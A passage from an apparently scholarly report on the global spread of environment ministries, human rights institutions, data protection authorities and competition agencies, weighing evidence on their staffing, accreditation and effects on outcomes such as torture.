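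AidData connects this with a puzzling finding in the book *Greening Aid* that, other things being equal, countries in more environmental treaties received less environmental aid. Donors may have been giving aid to build capacity where there was little of it, rather than to reward a record of commitment. If so, a government with a new ministry and no environmental record was an attractive recipient. The causation could also run the other way, since donors may raise their aid after a government announces plans for a ministry.

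If global expectations can raise the hazard, weaker expectations should lower it. *Undercutting Environmentalism* (2026), a conference paper, attributes a dramatic recent slowdown in environmental protection to a shift in world society. Its data cover treaty ratifications, climate policies, solar power and greenhouse gas emissions, but not ministries. Most countries had already founded a ministry before the slowdown, so for them a loss of global enthusiasm could only show up in what happens to the ministry afterward, which founding-date studies don't follow.

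### The dispute over mere show

The sociologist Frederick Buttel objected to the 2000 study in the same issue of the *American Sociological Review*. A state can have parks, ministries and assessment laws and still do little to protect its environment, so the study may have explained only how the appearance of protection spread. The objection is stronger because world polity theorists themselves expect copied structures to diverge from what states actually do.

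Frank, Hironaka and Schofer replied in *Environmentalism as a Global Institution* (2000) that the spread was a real change in what people everywhere expect of a state, and that it has consequences even where individual structures are hollow. Hironaka and Schofer later illustrated this with impact assessments. A government may treat the assessment of a dam as paperwork, but it gives the dam's opponents a document to attack and a procedure to invoke. Hironaka eventually developed a similar argument into her Bee Swarm.

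Buttel was right about what the data could support in 2000. None of the five indicators measured whether the air or water improved, and a hazard ratio for founding a ministry could not show whether they had. The reply is a hypothesis about consequences, and testing it requires data such as emissions. The objection does not weaken the findings on the narrower question of why governments created the structures. If anything, one would expect structures that are mostly for show to spread by imitation.

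### Human rights commissions and ombudsmen

Human rights institutions come in two main forms, which allows a comparison that environment ministries don't. An ombudsman is usually one official who investigates complaints about public administration. Sweden created the first in 1809, long before the international human rights movement. A human rights commission has several members and a broader mandate, which can include education, advice on legislation and inquiries into abuses.

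*National Incorporation of Global Human Rights* (2009), by Jeong-Woo Koo and Francisco Ramirez, tests two explanations for the spread of both between 1966 and 2004. The first, which they call neo-realist, is that governments adopt an institution when national circumstances make it easy and sensible. The second, the world polity explanation, is that adoption rises with the number of human rights organisations and conferences in the world, the number of countries that already have the institution, and a country's own links to international bodies.

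Koo and Ramirez found support for both explanations for commissions, but only the changing state of the world polity made a difference for ombudsmen. One plausible reason is that commissions pose a greater political risk. A government with something to hide will look at its own circumstances before creating a commission that can hold a public inquiry into police torture, whereas an ombudsman who handles complaints about late pensions is a risk to hardly anyone. If this is correct, domestic conditions matter more when an agency might cause trouble for the government, and agencies that pose little risk can spread almost on international fashion alone.

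The ombudsman result is also the most vulnerable to the baseline problem. The number of human rights conferences held worldwide in a given year is the same for every country, and it grew while the Cold War was ending and dozens of dictatorships were falling. A count of previous adopters has the same weakness, because it nearly always rises and so will tend to predict further adoption even if governments pay no attention to each other.

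Kim (2013), in *International Nongovernmental Organizations and the Global Diffusion of National Human Rights Institutions*, gives a more specific account of how the influence spreads through campaigning organisations. He asks why governments in the developing world would create permanent, independent bodies with legal powers, when such bodies can grow beyond their founders' control even under adverse conditions. Using event-history analysis, he finds that international human rights groups raised the rate at which governments adopted national human rights institutions, after controlling for the UN, regional organisations and other rival explanations. He argues that the groups explained these institutions to local activists, strengthened those activists, and shamed governments in front of an international audience.

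Such a statistical link could arise because campaigners go where they expect to win, so Kim also traces events in South Korea and Malaysia to see whether the groups did what his theory requires. International groups could influence both governments, although South Korea's was sympathetic and Malaysia's was embarrassed. South Korea's commission opened in 2001 under Kim Dae-jung, a former political prisoner who had promised one as a presidential candidate, and activists fought the justice ministry for years over its independence. Malaysia's parliament passed its founding law in 1999 under Mahathir Mohamad, whose government was facing international criticism over the arrest and beating of his former deputy, Anwar Ibrahim.

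Kim's finding also makes the earlier results harder to interpret, since the same positive coefficient on a country's links to international non-governmental organisations can support two explanations. World polity researchers treat those links as a sign that the country has absorbed global models. In Kim's account, the organisations matter because they campaign and embarrass people. A government that has absorbed a model may be content with an agency in name only, but campaigners who spent years demanding a commission are likely to notice if it has no investigators.

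Ramirez was one of Meyer's co-authors on *World Society and the Nation-State*, and Frank, Hironaka and Schofer had all worked with Meyer on the 1997 environmental study. Their results come from one research tradition, with shared measures and assumptions, so they are not five or six independent confirmations. Aklin, Urpelainen and Kim, who came from outside that tradition, also found strong international influence but gave a larger role to domestic politics and to pressure.

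### Data protection laws

Researchers have counted data protection laws more carefully than they have explained their spread. Graham Greenleaf, an Australian legal scholar, has published a running count for more than a decade. He found 80 countries with a data privacy law at the end of 2009, 142 at the end of 2019 and 172 in early 2025. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a membership body, reports a lower number, 144. *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*, by Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey, covers changes up to the second half of 2024. The counts differ partly because Greenleaf includes self-governing territories with their own laws, such as Jersey, and laws that have passed but are not yet in force.

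Greenleaf's totals grew by about six a year both in the 2010s and between 2020 and 2024, but the hazard rose. If roughly 230 countries and territories could pass such a law, an average of 119 lacked one during the 2010s, which gives a yearly hazard of 6.2 / 119 ≈ 5 percent. Between 2020 and 2024, the average number without a law was 73, which gives 6 / 73 ≈ 8 percent. The countries still without a law were therefore adopting one at a higher rate than in the 2010s, although one might have expected the holdouts to be the least willing.

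Most of the evidence on causes comes from case histories. Colin Bennett's *Regulating Privacy* (1992) compared Sweden, West Germany, Britain and the United States, and considered technology, imitation, expert networks, international harmonisation and outside pressure as explanations. Britain is his clearest example of outside pressure. The government had shown little enthusiasm for a privacy law, but British businesses worried that countries with such laws would stop sending them data, and Parliament passed one in 1984.

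The pressure sometimes came from an existing authority. In 1989 the French data protection authority refused to let Fiat's French branch send employee records to Italy, which had no data protection law, until the company signed a contract promising French standards of protection. Such officials had a practical reason to want authorities in other countries, and they pressed for the EU's 1995 directive. Italy passed its law in 1996. An agency with the power to block something could thus help spread its own model in a way that an agency without powers hardly could.

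Trade explains less of the spread outside Europe. Roughly 140 of the jurisdictions on Greenleaf's list are outside the European Economic Area, and fewer than twenty have ever received an "adequacy" decision from the European Commission. Companies elsewhere can use standard contracts to receive personal data from Europe instead. Some governments without a decision may have hoped for one, but it seems unlikely that most did.

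The content of the laws does point to European influence. According to Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey, many of the laws that countries amended in late 2024 moved closer to international standards such as the EU's regulation. Malaysia, for example, introduced a 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches, a duty to appoint data protection officers and new rules on transfers abroad. Peru set a 48-hour deadline, which is shorter than the EU's. Cameroon, Ethiopia, Malawi, Moldova and Vatican City, which has fewer than a thousand residents, brought in new laws in the same half-year.

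The United States was the largest country without a comprehensive national privacy law in the IAPP count, ahead of Pakistan, Bangladesh, Iran and Iraq. It is rich, it has more of the relevant companies than anywhere else, and few countries have denser international ties. Domestic demand and world polity theory would both have predicted that it would adopt such a law early. Instead it relies on laws for particular sectors and a patchwork of state laws. Congress came close to passing a national law in 2024 but failed, so a domestic legislature can evidently resist a global model for half a century.

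### Competition laws

Canada passed the first modern competition law in 1889, a year before the United States. In *Competition Law Around the World from 1889 to 2010* (2018), the legal scholars Anu Bradford and Adam Chilton score what each law contains on a Competition Law Index from 0 to 1. A law scores higher if, for instance, it covers mergers as well as cartels, lets injured firms sue, or contains fewer exemptions. Unlike founding dates, these scores distinguish a country with a short, narrow statute from one with a full set of rules.

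A country's score still measures only the text of its law. A parliament can quickly raise it by adopting a chapter on mergers, even if nobody in the competition office has ever analysed a merger. Bradford and Chilton recognised this limitation and helped build a separate dataset on the agencies' resources and enforcement.

A law's text also contains evidence of where the law came from. With founding dates alone, researchers must infer copying from timing, but two countries that act in the same year may have acted independently. Shared wording is much harder to explain by coincidence. In *The Global Dominance of European Competition Law Over American Antitrust Law* (2019), Bradford, Chilton, Katerina Linos and Alexander Weaver compared competition statutes with the European and American models and found that countries had copied the European one more widely.

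They give two reasons: the EU promotes its rules through trade agreements, and its model is easier to copy. American antitrust law consists of a few broad sentences and more than a century of court decisions, while European law sets out its prohibitions in more detail and gives enforcement to an administrative agency. A government that wants a competition law quickly can translate the European one. How easy a law is to copy has little to do with whether the resulting agency will work. It may even make failure more likely, because a country can adopt a detailed statute without having any of the economists needed to apply it.

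### The four adoption curves

Current totals for the other two agencies are rougher. The UN Environment Programme's *Environmental Rule of Law* (2019) reported that 164 countries had a cabinet-level body responsible for environmental protection as of 2017. About 120 NHRIs were accredited under the Paris Principles in the mid-2020s, and the number is higher under looser definitions.

| Agency or law | First national adopter | Fastest spread | Latest number |
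|---|---|---|---|
| Environment ministries | Britain among the earliest, 1970 | Around 1990, after a smaller wave in the early 1970s | 164 countries (2017) |
| Human rights institutions | France, 1947 | 1990s and 2000s | About 120 accredited |
| Data protection laws | Sweden, 1973 | 2010s, with a similar pace since | 172 (Greenleaf) or 144 (IAPP) |
| Competition laws | Canada, 1889 | 1990s | More than 130 |

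The totals aren't fully comparable, because two rows count agencies and two count laws. A data protection law usually provides for an authority, but some countries give the job to an existing ministry, and others pass the law years before they appoint anyone.

Three of the four kinds of agency spread quickly in the 1990s. International models for each were spreading then, but the decade also began with the break-up of the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia. About twenty new states had to design entire governments at once, and many older ones were becoming democracies or opening their markets. Some of the apparent diffusion between countries was therefore a common response to this upheaval. Data protection is a useful exception because its fastest decade came long after.

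AI safety institutes have so far spread faster than any of these. Six years after Sweden passed its data protection law, only about half a dozen other countries had one. Less than a year after the first AI safety institute, seven jurisdictions had one or something close to it. The comparison slightly overstates how much faster the institutes spread, because a data protection law needs a parliamentary majority, while an institute can begin with a minister's announcement.

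### What a founding date leaves out

These studies use very simple data. The Quality of Government (QoG) Institute in Gothenburg distributes the founding dates of environment ministries as a single variable, described in *Environmental ministry establishment*. The variable covers 1960 to 2010 and is 1 in the year a country establishes a national ministry and 0 in every other year. It doesn't measure capacity, so a ministry with two thousand inspectors is coded the same as one with almost no staff.

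The variable is also 0 for every year after the founding. If a government abolishes its ministry ten years later, or merges it with the mining department, nothing in the data changes. This doesn't affect an event-history study of foundings, which drops each country after its founding. But a curve built by adding up foundings can only rise, so it can't be read as a count of agencies that still exist. The state break-ups also affect the count, because QoG lists Czechoslovakia, the Czech Republic and Slovakia as three separate countries, each with a possible founding of its own.

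An agency's founding date may be uncertain. In the Philippines, for example, the privacy commission got its first commissioners years after the law that founded it. Founding-date studies normally use the date of the law because it is on record everywhere, while an agency's first working day often isn't.

These limits matter more for judging the agencies than for explaining their spread. The studies found that international ties, aid and campaigns led many countries beyond those able to pay for an agency to found one. A founding date is therefore a poor guide to how many people worked at an agency. It would have been a fair sign of capacity if wealth and need had decided which countries founded one, because most founders would then have been able to pay for it.

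## Counts of staff, budgets and powers: how much capacity stood behind the names

The dates when agencies opened are easy to find, but few people have counted their staff. Data protection authorities survey one another every three years. Human rights institutions grade their peers, mainly on independence. Researchers have assembled staff and case figures for many competition agencies, but nobody has a worldwide headcount for environment ministries. We can therefore make a rough estimate of how many data protection authorities have almost no capacity, but only a partial assessment of the other three kinds of agency.

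### Data protection authorities

The first broad count used a questionnaire that the international conference of data protection authorities sent to its members in 2017. Fazlioglu's *How DPA Budget and Staffing Levels Mirror National Differences in GDP*, written for the IAPP, analysed the answers and added figures from several German state authorities. It covers 90 authorities, mostly for 2016, and combines those in the same country. The median country spent $1.7 million and employed 32 people. The means were much higher, at $9.5 million and 85 people, because a few countries had very large authorities. The United States, Mexico, Germany, Canada and Italy accounted for about 65 percent of total spending.

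Part of this concentration arises because the survey counted the Federal Trade Commission's entire consumer protection budget for the United States, $175 million, which also pays for work on misleading advertising and financial fraud. Without the United States, the other four countries would still have about 48 percent of the remaining total.

| Region | Median staff per country | Median budget per country | Authorities in the data |
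|---|---|---|---|
| South and Central America | 13 | $0.4 million | 3 |
| Africa and the Middle East | 14 | $0.5 million | 8 |
| Europe | 34 | $2.2 million | 60 |
| Asia and Oceania | 77 | $6.9 million | 7 |
| North America | 647 | $58 million | 12 |

Outside Europe, these medians are based on very few countries. North America has only three, so its median budget is Mexico's and its median staff count is the US figure. The South and Central American medians come from three authorities.

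Fazlioglu found that budgets rose with a country's GDP and staff with its population, and concluded that the disparities largely reflect the world's distribution of money and people, as world polity theory would predict. Smaller economies also have fewer companies to supervise, so some of the difference is harmless. But even in a small economy, an authority needs at least a few lawyers, investigators and people who understand databases. An authority with 13 or 14 staff, including the director and the accountant, can't have many of each.

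The conference has since renamed itself the Global Privacy Assembly and repeated its survey twice. In the 2023 round, described in the Assembly's *Navigating the global data privacy landscape*, 78 of 137 members answered, 42 of them European.

| Full-time staff | 2020 census (70 authorities) | 2023 census (78 authorities) |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 14% | 8% |
| 10 to 49 | 39% | 35% |
| 50 to 99 | 20% | 22% |
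| 100 to 249 | 19% | 26% |
| 250 or more | 9% | 10% |

The median authority had between 10 and 49 staff in 2020 and between 50 and 99 in 2023, but different authorities answered in the two years, so the difference could reflect who replied. The members' answers about their own recent changes are better evidence of growth. Compared with the year before, 49 of the 78 had more staff and 8 had fewer, while 56 had a larger budget and 10 a smaller one.

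Budgets varied even more than staff. The largest budget, above $300 million, was more than four times the second largest. About 31 percent of the authorities had less than $1 million, 28 percent had between $1 million and $5 million, and most of the rest had between $5 million and $50 million. The census's summary describes budgets as mostly below $1 million, which contradicts its breakdown.

Legal powers were far more common than a heavy caseload. Of the authorities that answered, 94 percent could compel organisations to hand over information and 84 percent could carry out mandatory searches of premises, but 23 of the 78, or 29 percent, took on fewer than 50 cases for investigation in the year. The authorities interpret "investigate" differently, so their case numbers are only roughly comparable. Still, the pattern is plausible, because a parliament can grant search powers in a single clause,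 but an authority needs inspectors to use them.

### What the European figures add

Europe's data protection authorities are easier to compare because they enforce the same regulation and nearly all report to the European Data Protection Board, on which their heads sit. The regulation also requires governments to give them the people, money and premises they need. If a legal duty to fund an agency could keep it from existing in name only, we would expect to see that effect in Europe.

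According to the European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024), data protection authorities' budgets rose by more than half in 13 EU member states between 2020 and 2024, and their staff by more than a quarter in 14. Ireland's authority, which supervises many of the large American technology companies, grew from 145 to 260 posts. Greece, however, cut its authority's budget by 15 percent.

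Most authorities still considered their resources insufficient. In the board's survey (EDPB 2023), 57 percent said they were not properly equipped to contribute to joint work on cross-border cases. Only eleven of the thirty countries expected to have more than 100 posts in 2024, and Germany's figure combines most of its federal and state authorities.

The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) studied what the shortage meant in practice. Between June 2022 and June 2023 it held 70 interviews at authorities in all 27 member states, usually with the head, an official responsible for cooperation and one who dealt with complaints. It found that newer authorities and those in smaller countries were generally worse off. Many authorities gave priority to complaints, which the regulation obliges them to handle even when trivial, and had little time left for their own investigations. Staff at two authorities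 said they couldn't deal with every complaint. Hiring was also hard, because companies paid more and public recruitment competitions tended to attract generalists.

FRA did not check these statements, and officials in any agency have a reason to ask for more money. But FRA had reported similar shortages in 2010 and 2014, and the increases since then came with many new tasks, so an authority can double in size and still fall behind on its work.

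A headcount can show that an authority is too small to do its work, but it is a poor measure of how much a larger one achieves. In 2022 the Dutch authority had about 174 staff and made 17 decisions that used its corrective powers, which range from reprimands to fines. The Czech authority had 107 staff and made 8. Estonia's, with fewer than 100 staff, made 332. Productivity alone is unlikely to explain a more than thirtyfold difference per employee, because some authorities settle most complaints informally and national procedures differ in which cases end with a formal decision.

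### From law to working authority

All of these surveys went to authorities that already existed. A country that has passed a privacy law but not yet appointed anyone to enforce it has nobody to fill in a questionnaire. The gap can last a year or more than a decade:

| Country | Law passed | Leadership in office or authority at work | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | November 2019 | November 2020 | 1 year |
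| Brazil | August 2018 | November 2020 | 2 years |
| South Africa | November 2013 | December 2016 | 3 years |
| Philippines | August 2012 | March 2016 | 3½ years |
| Angola | June 2011 | October 2019 | 8 years |
| Cape Verde | January 2001 | 2015 | 14 years |

These are cases with a recorded delay, not a random sample, so their average isn't a base rate. The table also leaves out countries that never completed the process. Seychelles, for example, passed a data protection act in 2003, never brought it into force, and passed a replacement twenty years later.

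An authority with appointed leaders may still lack its full powers. South Africa's regulator opened in 2016 but could not enforce the law's main duties until July 2021, more than seven years after the law passed. Part of the delay was deliberate, because the government gave organisations a year to comply after the main provisions took effect. Brazil also postponed its authority's power to impose penalties until August 2021. Such transition periods have a known end date, unlike a government's failure to appoint a commissioner.

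The starting date can change how we judge an agency. The Philippine commission still existed only on paper in the fourth year after its founding law. But in the 2017 survey, about a year after its first commissioners took office, it reported roughly 95 staff, judging by Fazlioglu's remark that Mexico's 867 were about nine times as many. That is three times the median for all countries. The commission was also one of six authorities that answered the survey without giving a budget.

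### How human rights institutions grade one another

The most complete source on human rights institutions is the set of grades given by their worldwide association, the Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions (GANHRI), which accredits members against the Paris Principles. An A means full compliance and a B means partial compliance. Representatives of other human rights institutions, one from each of four regions, conduct the reviews. According to the Asia Pacific Forum's *Assisting members with international accreditation*, they review an institution when it first applies, every five years after that, and whenever a change in its circumstances might affect its compliance.

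An institution with an A can speak in its own right at the UN Human Rights Council, and can vote and hold office in GANHRI. One with a B may attend GANHRI's meetings but can't vote or hold office. Governments also like their institutions to have an A, because it suggests to other states that they tolerate an independent critic.

| Date of GANHRI's chart | A | B | C (non-compliant) |
|---|---|---|---|
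| May 2019 | 79 | 35 | 10 |
| January 2021 | 84 | 33 | 10 |
| November 2024 | 91 | 27 | no longer listed |

The share of institutions with an A grade, excluding those with the old C grade, rose from 69 percent in GANHRI's *Chart of the Status of National Institutions* (2019) to 72 percent in the 2021 chart and 77 percent in the 2024 chart. Some of the rise came from promotions, including those of Sri Lanka's commission, which regained its A, and Pakistan's, which received one for the first time, both with help from the Asia Pacific Forum. GANHRI reported 119 members in its annual report for 2025.

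Downgrading an institution is a slow process. The accreditation committee first recommends the downgrade and gives the institution a year to respond, and the institution keeps its A rating during that year. It can challenge the recommendation before GANHRI's leadership, and if the challenge fails, the matter returns to the committee.

India's National Human Rights Commission has been through most of these steps. Front Line Defenders' *Joint Submission to GANHRI Regarding Review of the Accreditation Status* (2026) traces the committee's formal concerns back to 2011 and lists further criticism in 2016, 2017, 2023, 2024 and 2025. In March 2025 the committee recommended downgrading the commission from A to B. Human Rights Watch's *GANHRI Members Should Sustain Pressure for Reforms* (2026) gives the commission's ability to work independently as the main issue. The commission's challenge failed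 in December 2025, and the committee then moved its review from March to November 2026. Shrivastava's *International Downgrading Of NHRC Shows Downslide Of Indian Human Rights Protection Framework* (2026) reported in early December that an Indian Supreme Court judge had cited the downgrading as a sign of decline. The commission had thus kept its A rating for about fifteen years after the committee's first warning.

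These grades are a limited measure of capacity, because the Paris Principles are mainly about an institution's legal foundation: a broad mandate, secure terms of office, members from different parts of society, and funding that the government can't use to control it. The reviewers can check most of this from a statute. Applicants also submit their staff numbers, budget and an annual report, but the reviewers are a few colleagues from other countries who don't observe investigators at work. GANHRI's charts list only the grade. Regional networks such as the Asia Pacific Forum help members prepare for the review, which may lead to real reforms or just to better applications.

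A capable body can therefore receive a B. Belgium's Unia, an equality body with roughly a hundred staff, has a B because its mandate doesn't cover all human rights. An institution can also have an A while doing poor work. Factly's *Data*, an analysis by an Indian data journalism site, found that India's commission had recorded the nature of the incident as "others" in about 90 percent of its registered cases. Such records would make it hard for the commission or anyone else to see which abuses were becoming more common.

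The committee sometimes looks beyond the statute. In India, for example, it objected to police officers investigating complaints that might concern the police. But outsiders often disagree with the grades. In the Egyptian Forum's *Civil Society Organizations Question GANHRI's Continued "A Status" Accreditation* (2026), human rights groups challenge the A that Egypt's council still holds. The grades can also lag behind events. Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, but the committee did not decide to open a special review of the country's commission until its session in early 2023 (GANHRI, 2023).

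The share with an A also depends on which bodies are counted. The 91 institutions with an A are 77 percent of those on GANHRI's chart, but only about half of the 178 bodies in the broadest count that Goodman and Pegram cite. Those not on the chart may never have applied, or may be ombudsmen with a narrow mandate. We can't assume that they exist only in name, but nobody has graded them.

### Competition agencies

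Bradford and Chilton's dataset on agencies, built with Christopher Megaw and Nathaniel Sokol and introduced in *Competition Law Gone Global* (2019), covers resources and activities in 100 jurisdictions from 1990 to 2010. Their data on the texts of competition laws cover 130. Researchers can read any published statute, but data on staff and cases are available only if the agency kept and shared them. Some of the missing agencies may have been busy but kept poor records. Still, it's a fair guess that agencies with little to report are more common among the missing 30 than among the 100.

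For more recent years, the main source is the OECD's series *Competition Trends*, which draws on a database of budgets, staff, cartel decisions and merger reviews in more than 70 jurisdictions since 2015. To measure growth, the OECD compares only agencies that supplied figures for every year in question, so a change in who answered can't produce a false trend. This makes the series a better guide to growth than the privacy census. But the agencies that report every year are probably the better organised ones. The database also covers little more than half of the jurisdictions with a competition law, chiefly OECD members and others that take part in the OECD's competition work, so it can't show how many agencies elsewhere have only a handful of staff.

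The number of investigations a competition agency starts on its own is probably a better sign of capacity than its total number of decisions. Most modern competition laws require companies to notify the agency of large mergers, so it receives those cases without having to look for them. A cartel, however, stays hidden until someone confesses, complains or investigates. A new agency could therefore look active by clearing fifty mergers a year without ever having searched an office.

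Competition laws can also go unenforced for years after they pass. India's parliament passed its Competition Act in December 2002, but the rules against cartels and abuse of dominance took effect only in May 2009. A court challenge over whether a judge should head the new commission caused much of the delay. Hong Kong passed its competition ordinance in June 2012 and brought it fully into force in December 2015. A dataset of laws would show a modern competition regime in both places several years before companies could be penalized under it.

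### Environment ministries

The data are weakest for environment ministries, the most widespread of the four agencies. The UN Environment Programme's *Environmental Rule of Law*, the source for the number of ministries, also counted 176 countries with a framework environmental law. It concluded that weak enforcement was a worldwide problem, with causes including weak institutions, poor coordination between agencies, corruption and limits on campaigners. The report supports the view that many ministries are too weak for their task, but it has no census of staff or budgets to show how many.

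The most useful headcounts come from rich countries. Mol (2016), in *The environmental nation state in decline*, collected staff numbers for ministries and environmental agencies in 13 OECD countries, one of which, Australia, supplied only the direction of change. He compared a year around the 1990s with a more recent one:

| Country | Body | Earlier staff | Later staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Environment directorate | 1,000 (early 1990s) | 300 (2014) |
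| United Kingdom | Environment and food ministry | 7,000 (2002) | 2,100 (2014) |
| Canada | Environment department | About 10,000 (1991) | 6,400 (2014) |
| Germany | Ministry | More than 800 (1993) | Fewer than 700 (2013) |
| Germany | Federal environment agency | 1,000 (2004) | 1,500 (2014) |
| New Zealand | Ministry | 115 (1991) | 270 (2013) |
| United States | Environmental Protection Agency | 17,910 (1995) | 18,740 (2010) |

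Mol concludes that national environmental authorities in rich countries were stagnating and in some cases declining. He lists Britain, the Netherlands, Denmark, Canada and Australia among the countries with declining staff numbers. In Germany, the environment agency gained more posts than the ministry lost, so a ministry's own headcount can mislead. Some of Mol's numbers count people and others count full-time posts, and figures for two years can't show how staffing changed over two decades. Canada's environment department, for instance, fell below 5,000 staff in the late 1990s, recovered to nearly 7,000 by 2010 and then shrank again.

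Staff numbers are also hard to interpret without population. The American agency had about seventy times as many staff as New Zealand's ministry, but each had roughly 61 per million inhabitants. In both countries, lower levels of government do much of the inspection.

Even the smallest of these ministries had more than a hundred people in the early 1990s, so none existed in name only. However, none of the 13 countries is poor. Mol remarks that hardly any long-running databases on the capacity of environmental states exist, and they are even scarcer outside the OECD. The only evidence in his article that covers poorer countries is a World Economic Forum survey in which business leaders rated the strictness of environmental rules and enforcement from 1 to 7. Between 2004 and 2014 the average for all countries rose, while the OECD average stayed about the same. This may mean that ministries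 outside the OECD were getting stronger, but the ratings were executives' impressions and were not based on staff counts.

### Agencies that do not answer

Surveys are more likely to miss weak agencies than strong ones. An agency with six people may have nobody free to complete a long questionnaire in English, and a director with no results may not want to say so publicly. The agency may also not belong to the association that sends out the survey. In the 2017 privacy data, only 11 of the 90 authorities were in Africa, the Middle East, or South and Central America, although about twenty African countries alone had a privacy law by then.

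Silence is not proof of weakness. Several German state authorities didn't answer the 2017 survey, and Austria's answered without giving its budget. But the possible error is large, and simple arithmetic puts limits on it. Let $r$ be the share of agencies that answered, $p_a$ the share of those with some feature, and $p_s$ the unknown share among the silent ones. The share among all agencies is then:

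$$p = r\,p_a + (1 - r)\,p_s$$

In the 2023 privacy census, 78 of 137 members answered, so $r$ ≈ 0.57. Six of the 78 had fewer than ten staff, which makes $p_a$ ≈ 8 percent. The result depends on what one assumes about the 59 silent members:

| Assumption about the silent authorities | Share of all members with fewer than ten staff |
|---|---|
| None is that small | 4% |
| They resemble those that answered | 8% |
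| They are three times as likely to be that small | 14% |
| Half are that small | 26% |
| All are that small | 47% |

The first and last rows are extreme, but the survey results don't rule them out. Of the authorities that answered, 45 had at least 50 staff. By the same method, the share of all members with at least 50 staff is 33 percent if none of the authorities that didn't answer is that large, and 76 percent if all of them are.

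These limits apply only to members of the Global Privacy Assembly. Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey count 144 countries with a privacy law. The assembly's 137 members come from considerably fewer countries, since Germany, Canada and some others have several members each. Including authorities outside the assembly, and those that governments have promised but not yet opened, would probably raise the share with almost no staff.

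In the comparison below, an authority with at least 50 staff counts as clearly functioning, and one with fewer than ten counts as existing mostly in name. These thresholds are crude, because Liechtenstein may need only a few officials, while 50 would be very few for Indonesia. No comparable count exists for the other three agencies, so the table gives the nearest available measure.

| Agency | Clearly functioning | Little beyond the name | Quality of the data |
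|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection authorities | 33–76% of assembly members | 4–47% of assembly members | Fair: repeated surveys, good coverage in Europe, 43% of members silent in 2023 |
| Human rights institutions | No count; 77% of graded bodies have an A | No count; a B may reflect only a narrow mandate | Good on legal independence, poor on staff and daily work |
| Competition agencies | No count; resource or activity data cover 100 jurisdictions, against 130 for laws | No count; probably more common among agencies without data | Fair for richer countries, poor elsewhere |
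| Environment ministries | No worldwide count; all 12 rich countries with figures | No count | Poor: no census of staff or budgets |

Estimating the capacity of all the privacy authorities requires a guess about those that did not report staff numbers. If they are half as likely as the others to have at least 50 staff, and three times as likely to have fewer than ten, then about 45 percent of all members are clearly functioning and 14 percent exist in little more than name. The remaining 41 percent have between 10 and 49 staff. Headcount is least informative for this group, because thirty people could run a respectable authority in a country of one million but might do little except acknowledge complaints in a country of fifty million.

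## Statistical studies of results: did weak agencies change anything over time

Even an agency with a dozen staff might do some good. Hironaka expects weak institutions to matter in combination, and Simmons expects a written promise to help the people who want the government to keep it. If they are right, conditions should improve in the years after a country adopts an institution, even a weak one. Researchers have looked for such improvements mainly in torture and killings by the state, pollution and the performance of firms, because yearly figures on these exist for many countries. No such figures exist for breaches of privacy, which is probably why few cross-national studies examine what data protection authorities achieve.

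### Human rights institutions: worse for five years, then better

In *Conditional Decoupling* (2013), the sociologists Wade Cole and Francisco Ramirez followed more than 120 countries from 1981 to 2004. They looked separately at physical abuses, such as torture, unlawful killing and arbitrary imprisonment, and at civil and political rights, such as voting and free speech. Physical abuses fell in countries that founded a national human rights institution (NHRI), but only after about five years, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Education, where Ramirez was a professor. Abuses seemed to increase before that. Civil and political rights did not improve.

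Ramirez attributes the early increase to better reporting. He compares it to a new sexual harassment policy, which at first brings more complaints because people feel able to make them. The arithmetic is plausible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that police torture 1,000 people a year and outsiders learn of 20 percent of the cases, or 200. A commission then starts taking complaints, and outsiders learn of 30 percent. If torture falls by a tenth, known cases still rise to 270. They drop below 200 only once torture has fallen by more than a third. On this explanation, the fall in torture takes five years to outweigh the extra reporting, but it may have started earlier.

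Cole and Ramirez also sorted the institutions into classic ombudsmen, human rights commissions, and human rights ombudsmen, who combine the two roles. Physical abuses fell in the long run under all three types, and even commissions that governments had founded for show seemed to help.

Their example is Indonesia, where President Suharto created a commission in 1993, just before an international human rights conference, and put generals on it. The members took the job more seriously than critics expected and began to identify prisoners held without a clear charge or trial. Five years later, abuses had declined overall, but Suharto had also fallen from power in May 1998, so the decline is weak evidence of the commission's influence. The members' work on prisoners is better evidence because they did it while he was still in charge.

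Argentina fits the pattern less closely. A commission investigated past abuses after a change of government, but torture and arbitrary detention returned during the economic troubles of the 1990s. Reports of abuse rose again after Néstor Kirchner's government began new reforms in 2003, and later declined. The dataset ends in 2004, so that decline can illustrate the pattern but was not part of the evidence for it.

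According to Ramirez, commissions reduce torture but not censorship because nearly every government agrees that torture is wrong, so human rights organisations have concentrated their pressure there. Many governments don't regard limits on speech or voting as much of a problem. Commissions may also have more practical ways to act against torture, since they can visit a prison and ask for a prisoner's file but can't make an election competitive.

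Results for Latin America are similar. Physical abuses were lower between 1982 and 2006 where a human rights ombudsman was actually in office. That comparison counts a legally created but vacant post as no ombudsman, so it tests more than whether the office exists in law. An index of the offices' independence, including their funding, had no clear effect, though missing budget figures left few cases to compare.

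### The torture convention, with and without an institution

Ryan Welch (2017), in *National Human Rights Institutions*, asked whether having such an institution makes a government more likely to honour the UN Convention against Torture. Torture usually happens in secret, but an institution that takes complaints can pass information to courts and to people who might protest, and both can then put pressure on the government to stop.

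Welch used data on 153 countries from 1981 to 2007, with torture measured on a three-level scale. His controls included democracy, war, energy consumption (as a measure of wealth), population, judicial independence and past torture. He then calculated the effect for an average country, slightly democratic and at peace, with about 11 million people and an economy like Brazil's in 2006. If such a country had ratified the convention, having an NHRI made it substantially less likely to be in the worst category.

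Welch reports in a note that, among countries with an NHRI, ratifying the convention goes with *more* torture when everything else in his model is held constant. He suggests that the order of adoption may matter, since most countries ratified first, but his model compares countries by what they have in a given year, regardless of which came first. Taken together, his two results are fairly encouraging about the institutions but not at all about the treaty, because countries with both have less torture than countries with only the treaty and more than countries with only the institution.

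Independent courts had a larger effect on torture than anything else in the model. On these estimates, a government that could make only one reform would reduce torture more by making its courts independent than by opening a commission.

### Treaties, the cheapest promise

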